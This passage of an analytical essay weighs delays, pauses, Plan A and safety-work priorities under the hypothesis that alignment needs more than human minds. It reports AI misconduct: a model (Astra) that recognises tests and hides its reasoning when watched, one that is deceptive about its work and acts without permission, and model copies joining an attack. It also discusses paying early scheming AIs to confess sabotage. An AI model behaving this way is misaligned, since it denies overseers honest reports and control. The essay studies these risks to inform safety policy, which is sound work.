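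If T is 130, a developer who builds superintelligence after ten more years of the same research faces much the same odds as one who built it at the start. The delay helps only if people use it for something other than the same research. They could develop better minds. Security engineers could raise D from 120 to 150, so that a helper clever enough to solve the problem would still be correctable. Or governments could decide not to build superintelligence, which is the only safe choice if no solution exists.

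The timing of a delay can matter more than its length. If T is 130 and D is 150, a ten-year delay before anyone has a system above 130 helps little, while a one-year delay with a system at 140 might be enough. If D is 120 instead, spending that year with a system at 140 could be fatal.

### A ten-year delay in numbers

Take an invented choice between building superintelligence now and waiting ten years. If people can solve alignment, waiting cuts the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10%. If they can't, the risk is 60% either way. Waiting also adds a 1% chance of some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. For someone who gives the hypothesis a 30% chance, humanity's chances of survival are:

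- Building now: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 61%
- Waiting: 0.99 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 74%

Waiting is the better choice unless the probability of the hypothesis exceeds about 98%. Waiting raises the chance of survival by about 19 percentage points if the hypothesis is false, and lowers it by only 0.4 points if it is true. So even someone who is almost sure that people can't solve alignment should prefer to wait.

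This depends on two generous assumptions, that people use the ten years well and that waiting is nearly harmless.

| Change to the example | Waiting stops paying above |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Research cuts the risk only from 30% to 25% | 91% |
| The chance of another catastrophe is 5% | 89% |
| A rush after the delay raises the 60% risk to 65% | 78% |
| Research cuts the risk only to 25%, and the chance of another catastrophe is 5% | 38% |

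The last row describes a wasted decade in a dangerous world, and someone with a credence of 40% should reject that delay. But if the delay also led to better minds that cut the 60% risk to 30%, waiting would be worthwhile at any credence.

The example is only about whether humanity survives. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 620 million in ten years. If an aligned superintelligence could have saved most of them, a ten-year delay would mean hundreds of millions of preventable deaths.

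### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives these deaths a central place. He considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. He sees building superintelligence as more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette.

His simplest calculation supposes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligent medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. A launch that kills everyone with probability x still raises life expectancy if

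(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

He then lets the launch date vary. Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces it, so that the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt). Launching after t years gives an average of

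E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years of life. The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. With a starting risk of 60%, the formulas give:

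| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 60% |
| 1% | None | 60% |
| 2% | 5.5 years | 54% |
| 5% | 12.4 years | 32% |
| 10% | 11.1 years | 19% |
| 50% | 4.1 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.8 years | 1% |

The longest waits make sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace. Very fast research soon finishes the useful work, while very slow research adds almost no safety during a delay in which people die.

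If the hypothesis is true, ordinary research leaves the world near the top of this table, where people now alive would do best to launch at once, despite a 60% chance that it kills them all. On Bostrom's assumptions, launching gives them a 40% chance of 1,400 years of life, or 560 years on average, compared with 40 years if they never launch. Most people would probably conclude the opposite if they heard that nobody can solve alignment. If the risk is above 97% and research can't reduce it, never launching becomes the better choice. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain, so part of their disagreement with Bostrom is about how high the risk is.

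On this model, even the prospect of enhanced researchers may not justify waiting. In one example, they would cut the risk from 60% to zero, but only after 40 years, by which time about 63% of the people now alive would have died. Waiting would give an average of 540 more years of life, slightly less than the 560 from launching now. If the starting risk were 70%, launching now would give only 420 years, so waiting would be better.

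Anyone who also cares about future generations would find this choice much easier, since 40 years is a short time to wait to remove a 60% risk of extinction. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. As Bostrom summarises the result, the best time to launch is when safety is improving only as fast as those other dangers accumulate. If they amount to 0.1% a year, as in the ten-year example, waiting is worthwhile as long as research raises humanity's chance of surviving the launch by more than a thousandth of its current value each year. Under the hypothesis, ordinary research raises that chance by almost nothing, so on this view too, waiting is worthwhile only if it leads to better minds or to a decision not to build.

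Bostrom's choice of whose interests to count has drawn criticism. A reply in the online discussion *optimal timing for superintelligence* defends the paper as exploring this standpoint without claiming that it is the right one overall. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. At 58, he worries that AI may prevent him from reaching 65.

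Bostrom also adjusts the model in several ways, none of which changes the overall pattern much. Caring less about distant years generally lengthens the best wait, while better lives after the launch shorten it. The wait is also longer if people value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth, as most people probably do. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and should generally want an earlier launch, so a government that gives extra weight to the worst off would hurry more.

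A treatment that slows ageing would matter more. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, their risk of dying during a 50-year wait would be about the same as their current risk over ten years. Most people now alive could then expect to survive the wait for enhanced researchers. Narrow AI might help develop such a treatment, so it could make a long delay acceptable even if it could not help solve alignment.

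### Hurry, then pause

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should move quickly towards general AI and be ready to pause briefly once they have a system they could deploy, before they scale it up or release it widely.

He expects a burst of progress at that point. Until then, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once the real system exists, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, several slower years, and then a long period of fundamental research in which little changes. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore lasts from a few months to a few years. Sometimes it is better to speed up the earlier work, so that the burst comes sooner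 and fewer people die waiting.

This is good advice if T lies between C and D, because the real system could then solve the problem while people can still correct it. If T is above D, the real system is either too weak to find the solution or too dangerous to study, so hurrying brings the danger sooner without producing a system that can safely help.

In Bostrom's model, the developer learns about a system's risk from tests. The starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time research has cut the risk by a fifth, the developer runs another test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80% risk fails four times out of five, so the developer usually waits. The tests are good at catching high-risk systems but poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

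A system that recognises a test may not fail at the rate assumed in the model. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a real pause with this problem. OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers found that about half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

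### Plan A

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much longer pause, called Plan A. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, is a non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

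ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* gives the timetable:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China stop developing new models, while people keep using existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a body that governs AI development |
| 2030–2035 | AI rises in stages, but no higher than the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2039 | The cap stays while researchers finish their work on alignment |
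| From 2040 | If researchers have confirmed that it is safe, governments loosen the cap and AI helps to check each new generation |

Companies would also publish all their AI research, which would let others catch up and would make cheating easier to spot. Each side would be able to destroy the other's data centres if the other side broke the deal.

Under the cap, the world would still change very quickly. Rodriguez and Cox, in their account of an interview with Kokotajlo, describe AIs that are like human experts but cheaper and faster, and whose number doubles once or twice a year. Governments would use tradable computing permits to hold economic growth to one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans would still have jobs, and the rest would live on a share of the proceeds.

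A supplement on alignment explains why developers might pause near this level. It is a self-described very rough draft, written for Plan C, a harsher situation in which one responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises the supplement, identifies two thresholds as the most important. Min-H is the lowest level of general capability at which AIs could take over AI development and safety research, if they were also aligned. Max-C is the highest level at which people can still control an AI whether or not it is aligned.

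The roadmap's default is to pause at Min-H. Pausing earlier would leave researchers with less capable AIs to help them. Going further would add danger without speeding up the research much, because the more capable AIs would have to wait for people to understand and check their work. If Max-C turns out to be below Min-H, there is a case for pausing sooner, though the roadmap would probably favor accepting some risk of losing control to gain time later.

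Max-C is close to D. Min-H differs slightly from T, because an AI might be able to take over alignment research without being able to solve alignment. That difference matters a great deal under the strong form of the hypothesis, but hardly at all if researchers can solve alignment by doing much more of the kind of work they do now.

### If the cap comes before the solution

In Rodriguez and Cox's account, Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. Plan A gives researchers about a decade, with AI at or near the cap for half of it. If the AI population doubles once or twice a year, it grows by a factor of 16 to 256 from 2035 to 2039. The larger population could do far more work, but the deal is designed to keep each AI at the level of top human experts.

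So Plan A would be a large test of whether alignment needs more work or a better mind. The plan might well succeed if alignment needs only more work, but even millions of artificial experts would probably fail if it needs a better mind. If they had still failed by 2039, that would be much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than today's lack of a solution, although it could also mean that no solution exists.

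The plan discussed in *ai 2040 plan a* may be weakest on philosophy. One of the plan's authors agrees that making AIs philosophically competent may be very difficult, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully. The main hope is that many people will make progress over many years with AIs at roughly human level.

Under the hypothesis, the two proposals differ mainly over what to do if alignment is still unsolved in 2040. By the plan's own condition, the cap should stay. A developer following Bostrom's model might launch anyway, because once progress becomes very slow, waiting longer loses more life than it saves unless the remaining risk is extremely high.

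Keeping the cap would not solve the problem either. Governments could raise it gradually, but that won't help if there is a gap that bootstrapping can't cross. They could also use the capped AIs to produce better minds. The roadmap suggests, with very low confidence, that a huge effort might achieve whole brain emulation within three to five years of having fairly powerful AIs. It might cost trillions of dollars. The roadmap describes this as almost hopeless under Plan C, which leaves so little time, but Plan A would provide enough time and an economy large enough to pay for it.

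People might not need to fully trust the AIs they use to enhance humans or emulate brains. They could start with AIs under tight control, find a way to prevent scheming, and then use those AIs for the research. This is easier than aligning a superintelligence, because the AIs have to be good at neuroscience but don't have to judge what is best for humanity. If the hypothesis is true, producing better minds may be the most valuable thing Plan A could do, even though the plan relies mainly on other methods.

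The roadmap also considers a company in Plan C that gives up its lead. It could stop making its AI more capable, let rivals overtake it, and spend all its resources on safety research that the eventual winner could use. This would be a credible warning because the company would sacrifice so much to give it. But rivals might not use the research, chief executives would probably refuse, and if the hypothesis is true, the company would have no finished solution to pass on.

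The cap may be too high. A system at expert level in every field would also be an expert hacker and strategist, and vast numbers of copies would be doing most of the world's work. Weaker systems have already attacked Hugging Face together. If D is below the cap, Plan A's world could already be beyond correction in 2035, while its researchers still expected to have four years left.

### Objections to pausing

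Decker objects that researchers would find nothing deep during a pause for alignment research. This objection is stronger against stopping now than against Plan A or Bostrom's late pause, which both give researchers a powerful system to study. But researchers can't study systems above the cap, and the faults that matter most may appear only in those systems. So Decker may be right that researchers would find nothing deep, but wrong that it would then be safe to continue.

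A pause can also come too early. Bostrom warns that people may decide the early pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would be useful. The risk is serious under the hypothesis, because an early pause would produce no solution for its supporters to point to.

**Enforcement.** Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few factories can make. *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, describes how the two governments could license the buyers of new chips and trace existing chips through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Even a secret project that gathered all the rest would have only about one chip for every 66 the governments had found.

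That small share might not stay harmless. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the hidden chips could do within about four years what the whole stock can do today. Plan A would try to slow work on algorithms too. Buteau's *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* says the plan assumes, among other things, that dangerous AI will keep needing large amounts of computing power, and that inspectors can prove a data centre isn't secretly training a new model, which tracing its chips would not show.

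The politics may be harder than the inspections. Semafor's *View* says the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders suddenly set aside self-interest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more hopeful about America acting alone. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. That could allow a short unilateral pause, but not one nearly as long as Plan A's decade, let alone the time that genetic enhancement needs.

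**Accumulated computing power.** Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause. If the computing power available for one training run doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, and developers might use it all as soon as the pause ended. Such a jump would be especially bad for bootstrapping, which relies on small steps. Plan A limits the growth of computing power and raises capability in stages, but the limits would have to last beyond 2040. In the most extreme case Bostrom considers, a pause lasts until people can run a superintelligence on ordinary home computers, and then nobody can enforce the pause.

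**A short moratorium could also turn into a long AI winter or a permanent ban.** Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who wants to be in the sea but hesitates at the cold water. When the launch date arrives, people may decide to wait a little longer, then decide the same at every later date. This can happen even if nobody is inconsistent, because the people in charge will usually be healthy enough to want to wait a few more decades, and by then others will have replaced them.

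A permanent ban on building superintelligence would save people if alignment has no solution, but it would deny them the benefits of an aligned superintelligence if they could have solved the problem. If only a better mind can solve it, an open-ended ban could be useful as long as work on better minds continues. In that case, a ban that also made brain emulation or human enhancement politically impossible would block the only safe route to a solution.

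### An indefinite halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop well before Plan A's cap. Bostrom describes their proposal as a treaty with no end date that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better AI algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after genetically enhanced researchers have prepared for it. The AI Futures Project is less optimistic and thinks people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

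MIRI's proposal follows naturally from its belief that an AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust. If that is right, people can't safely get such an AI's help by pausing later, so the best time to stop is now.

Another invented example compares the two policies, assuming that the hypothesis is true. A long halt eventually leads to better minds and leaves a total risk of 30%, including everything that goes wrong in the meantime. A late pause leaves a risk of 15% if D is above T, because the helper solves the problem while people can still correct it, and 70% if D is below T. The late pause is then better only if we are at least 73% confident that D is above T. Nobody has good evidence for that much confidence, or for the assumption that a long halt would leave a risk as low as 30%.

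The main reason to doubt the 30% is that a halt would be hard to enforce. It would have to survive several changes of government in every major power while chips became cheaper and algorithms better. Bostrom fears that enforcing a ban would require a system of control so powerful that it could push the world towards totalitarianism. Decker's objection also applies in full, since researchers would have only today's systems to study. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they aren't relying on those researchers to find the solution.

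Larsen (2026) points out in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much detail. A scenario for the halt would need to show how the ban lasts until the first enhanced children grow up, and who then decides that they have solved the problem.

Some people don't think a halt is necessary. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that with the right choices, developers can make the risks "very small". thezvi calls this view the operational excellence theory of alignment, and thinks Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate. If the hypothesis is true, Amodei is wrong about superintelligence even if every developer executes flawlessly, because no human would know what the right choices were.

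More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed an open letter asking their government to support the development of tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan are not convinced that a slowdown will be necessary, and stress that it could delay cures and cheap robotic labour. They still want the government to prepare for one now, with measures it would not regret if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Work on chip tracking and inspection fits that description well, because Plan A and an indefinite halt would both need it, and a short pause agreed between America and China probably would too.

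## Which safety work keeps its value

Developers and funders have to choose safety work now, without knowing where T is. Some of that work is useful only if people can solve alignment themselves, while other work would be useful even if they can't.

### Direct attempts and better checking

If people can solve alignment, trying to solve it directly is the most valuable thing they can do. If T is above C, direct attempts can't succeed, but they are still useful. With C at 100 and T at 130, people may still be able to align a helper at 110, and they would probably learn how through research aimed at the whole problem. They would also leave a record of what had failed, which could help a more capable mind avoid repeating some of it.

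A funder can back direct work on alignment without expecting it to succeed. Suppose that a year spent building institutions that could enforce a ban is worth the same whether or not people can solve alignment, and that a year of direct work is worth three times as much if they can and nothing if they can't. Direct work is then the better choice if the chance that people can solve alignment is above one in three. The hundredth researcher on a project usually adds less than the first, so it makes sense to pay for some of both.

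Better ways of checking answers, such as scalable oversight, help most if T is between C and D, because people would then mainly need to tell a correctable helper's good answers from its bad ones. If people can solve alignment themselves, checking protects them from their own mistakes.

Checking is also useful when people can't get a solution at all, because it can stop them from believing a false one. In the earlier example of ten developers, reducing each one's chance of wrongly trusting its method from 10% to 1% would cut the chance of at least one such mistake from about 65% to about 10%. But a bad check could be worse than none, because if models can pass a test by recognising it, the test gives an overconfident developer another reason to go ahead.

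### Honesty and character

If T is above both C and D and someone builds a superintelligence anyway, the outcome depends a lot on the character the AI happens to have. Developers who can't guarantee good character might still make it more likely. Raising the chance from 30% to 40% would prevent disaster in one case out of ten, though it would not solve alignment.

Honesty probably deserves priority over most other virtues. An honest AI with mediocre values would tell people about those values if asked, and people might then be able to do something about them. If an AI deceives people for their own good, they get no warning when it is wrong about what is good for them.

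Character doesn't automatically improve with each model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within authorised limits and avoiding laziness. The new model was less lazy than earlier ones. So training a model to keep going past obstacles may also make it worse at accepting limits.

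Character work is useful in the other cases too. An honest helper between T and D is much more likely to hand over the real solution. If people can solve alignment, character training may be part of how they do it. If no solution exists, a good character might last for a while, but nobody could rely on it to last through later generations.

### Agreements with AIs

An AI with bad motives might cooperate if it expected to gain more from cooperating than from scheming. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, suggest paying misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and work with people. An AI powerful enough to take over would probably refuse, but an early schemer, meaning one that conspires against people but has no reasonable chance of taking over, may have no better option. The post, on Redwood Research's blog, describes a hypothetical company in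 March 2028 that can't tell whether its current model is scheming, while its safety team rushes to prepare for a more capable one.

An invented example shows what such an offer depends on. Suppose an AI values complete control of the world's resources at 100 and a small share at 60, because the first resources matter much more to it than the rest. Suppose it also thinks people have a 50% chance of keeping their promise.

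| AI | Chance of taking over | Value of scheming | Value of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early schemer | 2% | 2 | 30 |
| AI above the danger level | 80% | 80 | 30 |

The early schemer should accept the deal, but the stronger AI should refuse it, since the deal would be worth only 60 to it even if it were certain of receiving its share. An AI that valued every extra unit of resources equally would value a 1% share at only 1, so even the early schemer would refuse unless people offered much more.

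Developers and AIs would have trouble trusting each other to make deals. Developers often test models in fictional situations, so a model has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. An independent foundation could hold the payment so that the AI would not have to rely on the company's word. Developers, in turn, would have to consider that a model with no hidden goals might claim to have some in order to get paid, or because it thinks they want to hear it. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence, since an admission alone won't convince sceptics. A model would be more convincing if it pointed to code that it had secretly sabotaged. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the more basic question of what an AI even wants, since there may be nothing to offer a model that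 has no lasting wants.

People might have to make these agreements early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. An AI that knows it will win has no reason to accept a small share, and people who know they will win have less reason to offer one.

Agreements are most valuable if T is between C and D, because the AI can then offer a solution to alignment and has a reason to trade it. People could postpone payment until an aligned superintelligence has examined the AI's work, which would reward honesty even in research that nobody can check yet. But an AI that expects its sabotage to succeed won't care about a later examination. If T is above both C and D, early schemers don't have the solution, so they can offer only confessions and help with smaller problems.

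*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers deals that a few developers, researchers or private funders could start. It argues that these deals are worth more relative to other measures in worlds with little political will to restrain AI. One company could make a deal without the government action that a ban requires.

### Evidence for a ban, and the power to enforce it

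If the only AI able to solve alignment is one that people can't correct, or if alignment has no solution, people are safest when nobody builds superintelligence. Persuading governments of this would then be among the most valuable safety work.

Misbehaving AI hasn't been enough to persuade governments so far. After the incidents of summer 2026, some politicians in both main American parties backed limits on AI, but Donald Trump called worries that it could endanger humanity a "hoax", CBS News reported. Such incidents may fail to persuade people partly because each seems to have its own fix. A government would need to see the fixes keep failing on stronger models, preferably in research by people who don't profit from the result.

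OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert safeguards, whether models have tried to, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. Still, an unfavourable report from these assessors would be harder to dismiss than a warning from a rival company.

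In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic expects that if future large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers could show this convincingly only by using large models. If T is above D, the most convincing evidence might come from a system that nobody can safely build, so people would have to persuade governments with evidence from weaker models.

Evidence is also useful only if someone can act on it. Trump and six technology companies signed an accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, and Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its guardrails.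 None of these could enforce a worldwide ban. Institutions that could enforce one would be useful in all four cases, because a well-timed pause would also require them. If people can solve alignment, though, the same institutions could do harm by keeping a ban in place after it is no longer needed.

Containment (measures that limit what a misaligned AI can do) raises D, so it is most valuable if it can raise D above T.

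| Work | People can solve alignment | A correctable AI can | Only an AI beyond correction can | No solution exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attempts | Decisive | Help to align the helper | Small | Small |
| Better checking | High | Very high | Exposes false solutions | Exposes false solutions |
| Honesty and character | High | High | High if someone builds anyway | Uncertain and temporary |
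| Agreements with AIs | Moderate | High | Confessions and limited help | Confessions and limited help |
| Evidence for governments | Moderate | Helps to time a pause | Very high | Very high |
| Enforcement | Gives researchers time | Keeps AI below D | Very high | Very high |

### Early work and late work

The value of safety work also depends on when people do it. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives one reason to wait and several to start early. He calls the reason to wait nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that it addressed the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

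Ord's reasons to start early apply to particular kinds of work:

- Changing course helps more the sooner people do it.
- Lasting improvements in skill or organisation pay off for longer if they come early.
- Early effort can attract money and people, and these can attract more.
- Some projects consist of many stages that people must complete in order, as with the floors of a skyscraper. Ord calls this serial depth and is least certain about it.

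He thinks specific research done early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work that sets direction or produces growth could be worth ten times as much if done early. He made these rough judgements when the median expert in a survey gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He therefore recommended building general capacity first and leaving most specialist research for later decades.

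The safety work needed at a given date depends on where T is. If people can solve alignment and superintelligence is only a few years away, it is already late in Ord's sense. Researchers can study systems fairly close to the dangerous ones, and they should be doing the specialist work now. If alignment needs more than human intelligence, it is still early, even if superintelligence is just as close, because nobody who could finish the work exists yet.

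If only a better mind can solve a problem, the early work is to produce that mind and keep the world safe until it arrives. Human enhancement has more serial depth than almost any other project, because more money can't make children grow up faster. Trust between governments, or between developers and AIs, may also need a long record of kept promises.

Developing ways to check an AI's answers is a less obvious example. Suppose a correctable AI helper able to solve alignment appears in five years, governments can hold AI at that level for only one year, and a good checking method takes five years to develop. People would have to start on the method now, even though they wouldn't use it until the helper arrived.

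Ord makes an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is real or which part of it to work on. This is a good reason to continue direct attempts even if the hypothesis is probably true. Success would show that the hypothesis is false, and repeated failures that are informative would give people better reasons to change course.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic's 2023 essay is the closest thing to a plan for failure. It considers three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, success takes a large scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic ones, AI safety is "essentially unsolvable" because people can't control a system broadly more capable than they are, or give it values.

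Anthropic's essay says that in a pessimistic scenario the company's role would be to gather as much evidence as possible that safety techniques can't prevent catastrophe, and to warn the world's institutions so they can stop people from building dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, it might instead direct everyone's efforts towards safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. The essay doesn't separately consider a problem that only a better mind could solve. Either response would make sense in that case, but more safety research by people as they are now would not be enough.

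The essay describes the failure of safety techniques as a key sign that the problem can't be solved, but it doesn't say which techniques would have to fail, how often or by when. It also warns that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot, and that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic therefore says it should assume it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has enough evidence that it isn't.

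In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Under the hypothesis, Anthropic could therefore conclude that nobody knows how to align the next system, warn others, and still go on building because a rival is close behind. It may choose to wait anyway, as it did when it put off its next training run until January, but a voluntary delay gives less assurance than a promise to pause.

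OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed account in the Chinese financial press, the process works like this:

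1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review it, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, OpenAI starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

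These are good rules for catching a fault in a particular run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the rules don't cover deployment, and says developers should limit how often models may recognise tests before training must stop. Mowshowitz thinks following all of OpenAI's rules would be a big improvement, but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

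OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just at release, once a model reaches the Critical level. But that level describes how dangerous a model's abilities are, so OpenAI couldn't tell from it whether its researchers could align the model.

No developer appears to have said what result would show that alignment is beyond its researchers. OpenAI's actions suggest that it sees failure mainly as a reason to take longer. In August it held back its largest planned training run until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the company announced the hold. After withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI hoped to train new models from the same base. In November, it wrote in *Managing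 frontier AI risk* (2026) that it pauses training or holds back models "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". Taking longer is the right response if more time will help, but under the hypothesis no amount of ordinary research would be enough to align superintelligence.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate*. He expects more voluntary slowdowns until companies share safety standards, but he doesn't say what should happen if those standards prove impossible to meet.

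A stronger commitment would specify the test, the deadline and the response in advance. For example, a developer could have one team hide a harmful objective in a copy of each new model. If its auditors missed the objective in two successive generations, the developer would stop building more capable models until outside assessors agreed that the auditors could once again find such objectives. Failing this test would make it harder for the developer to treat every failure as a short delay, though it would not prove the hypothesis.

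### Could people survive a misaligned superintelligence?

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, because the harm an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea has nuclear weapons and a hostile government. With its present technology, it might have conquered the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated, and stronger countries can deter it. Barak accepts that a single superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would be fatal. But if many people have superintelligences and most of that power is aligned, a misaligned one might not be able to do much harm.

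This argument is strong if people can align superintelligence but some developers are careless. It is much weaker under the hypothesis, because the countries that deter North Korea have better technology than it does, whereas people might be able to align systems only up to about 110 and then face a misaligned one at 144. People might have far more systems on their side, which would help with tasks like searching software for weaknesses, but would help less against an attack that none of those systems could understand. People also can't count on misaligned AIs to keep each other in check, since about 700 copies of OpenAI's model joined the same attack in July.

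Even so, Barak's argument shows that D depends on the world around an AI as well as on the AI itself. Better security, stronger defences against pandemics, and a large number of aligned systems at 110 would each raise D, and together they might lift it above T.
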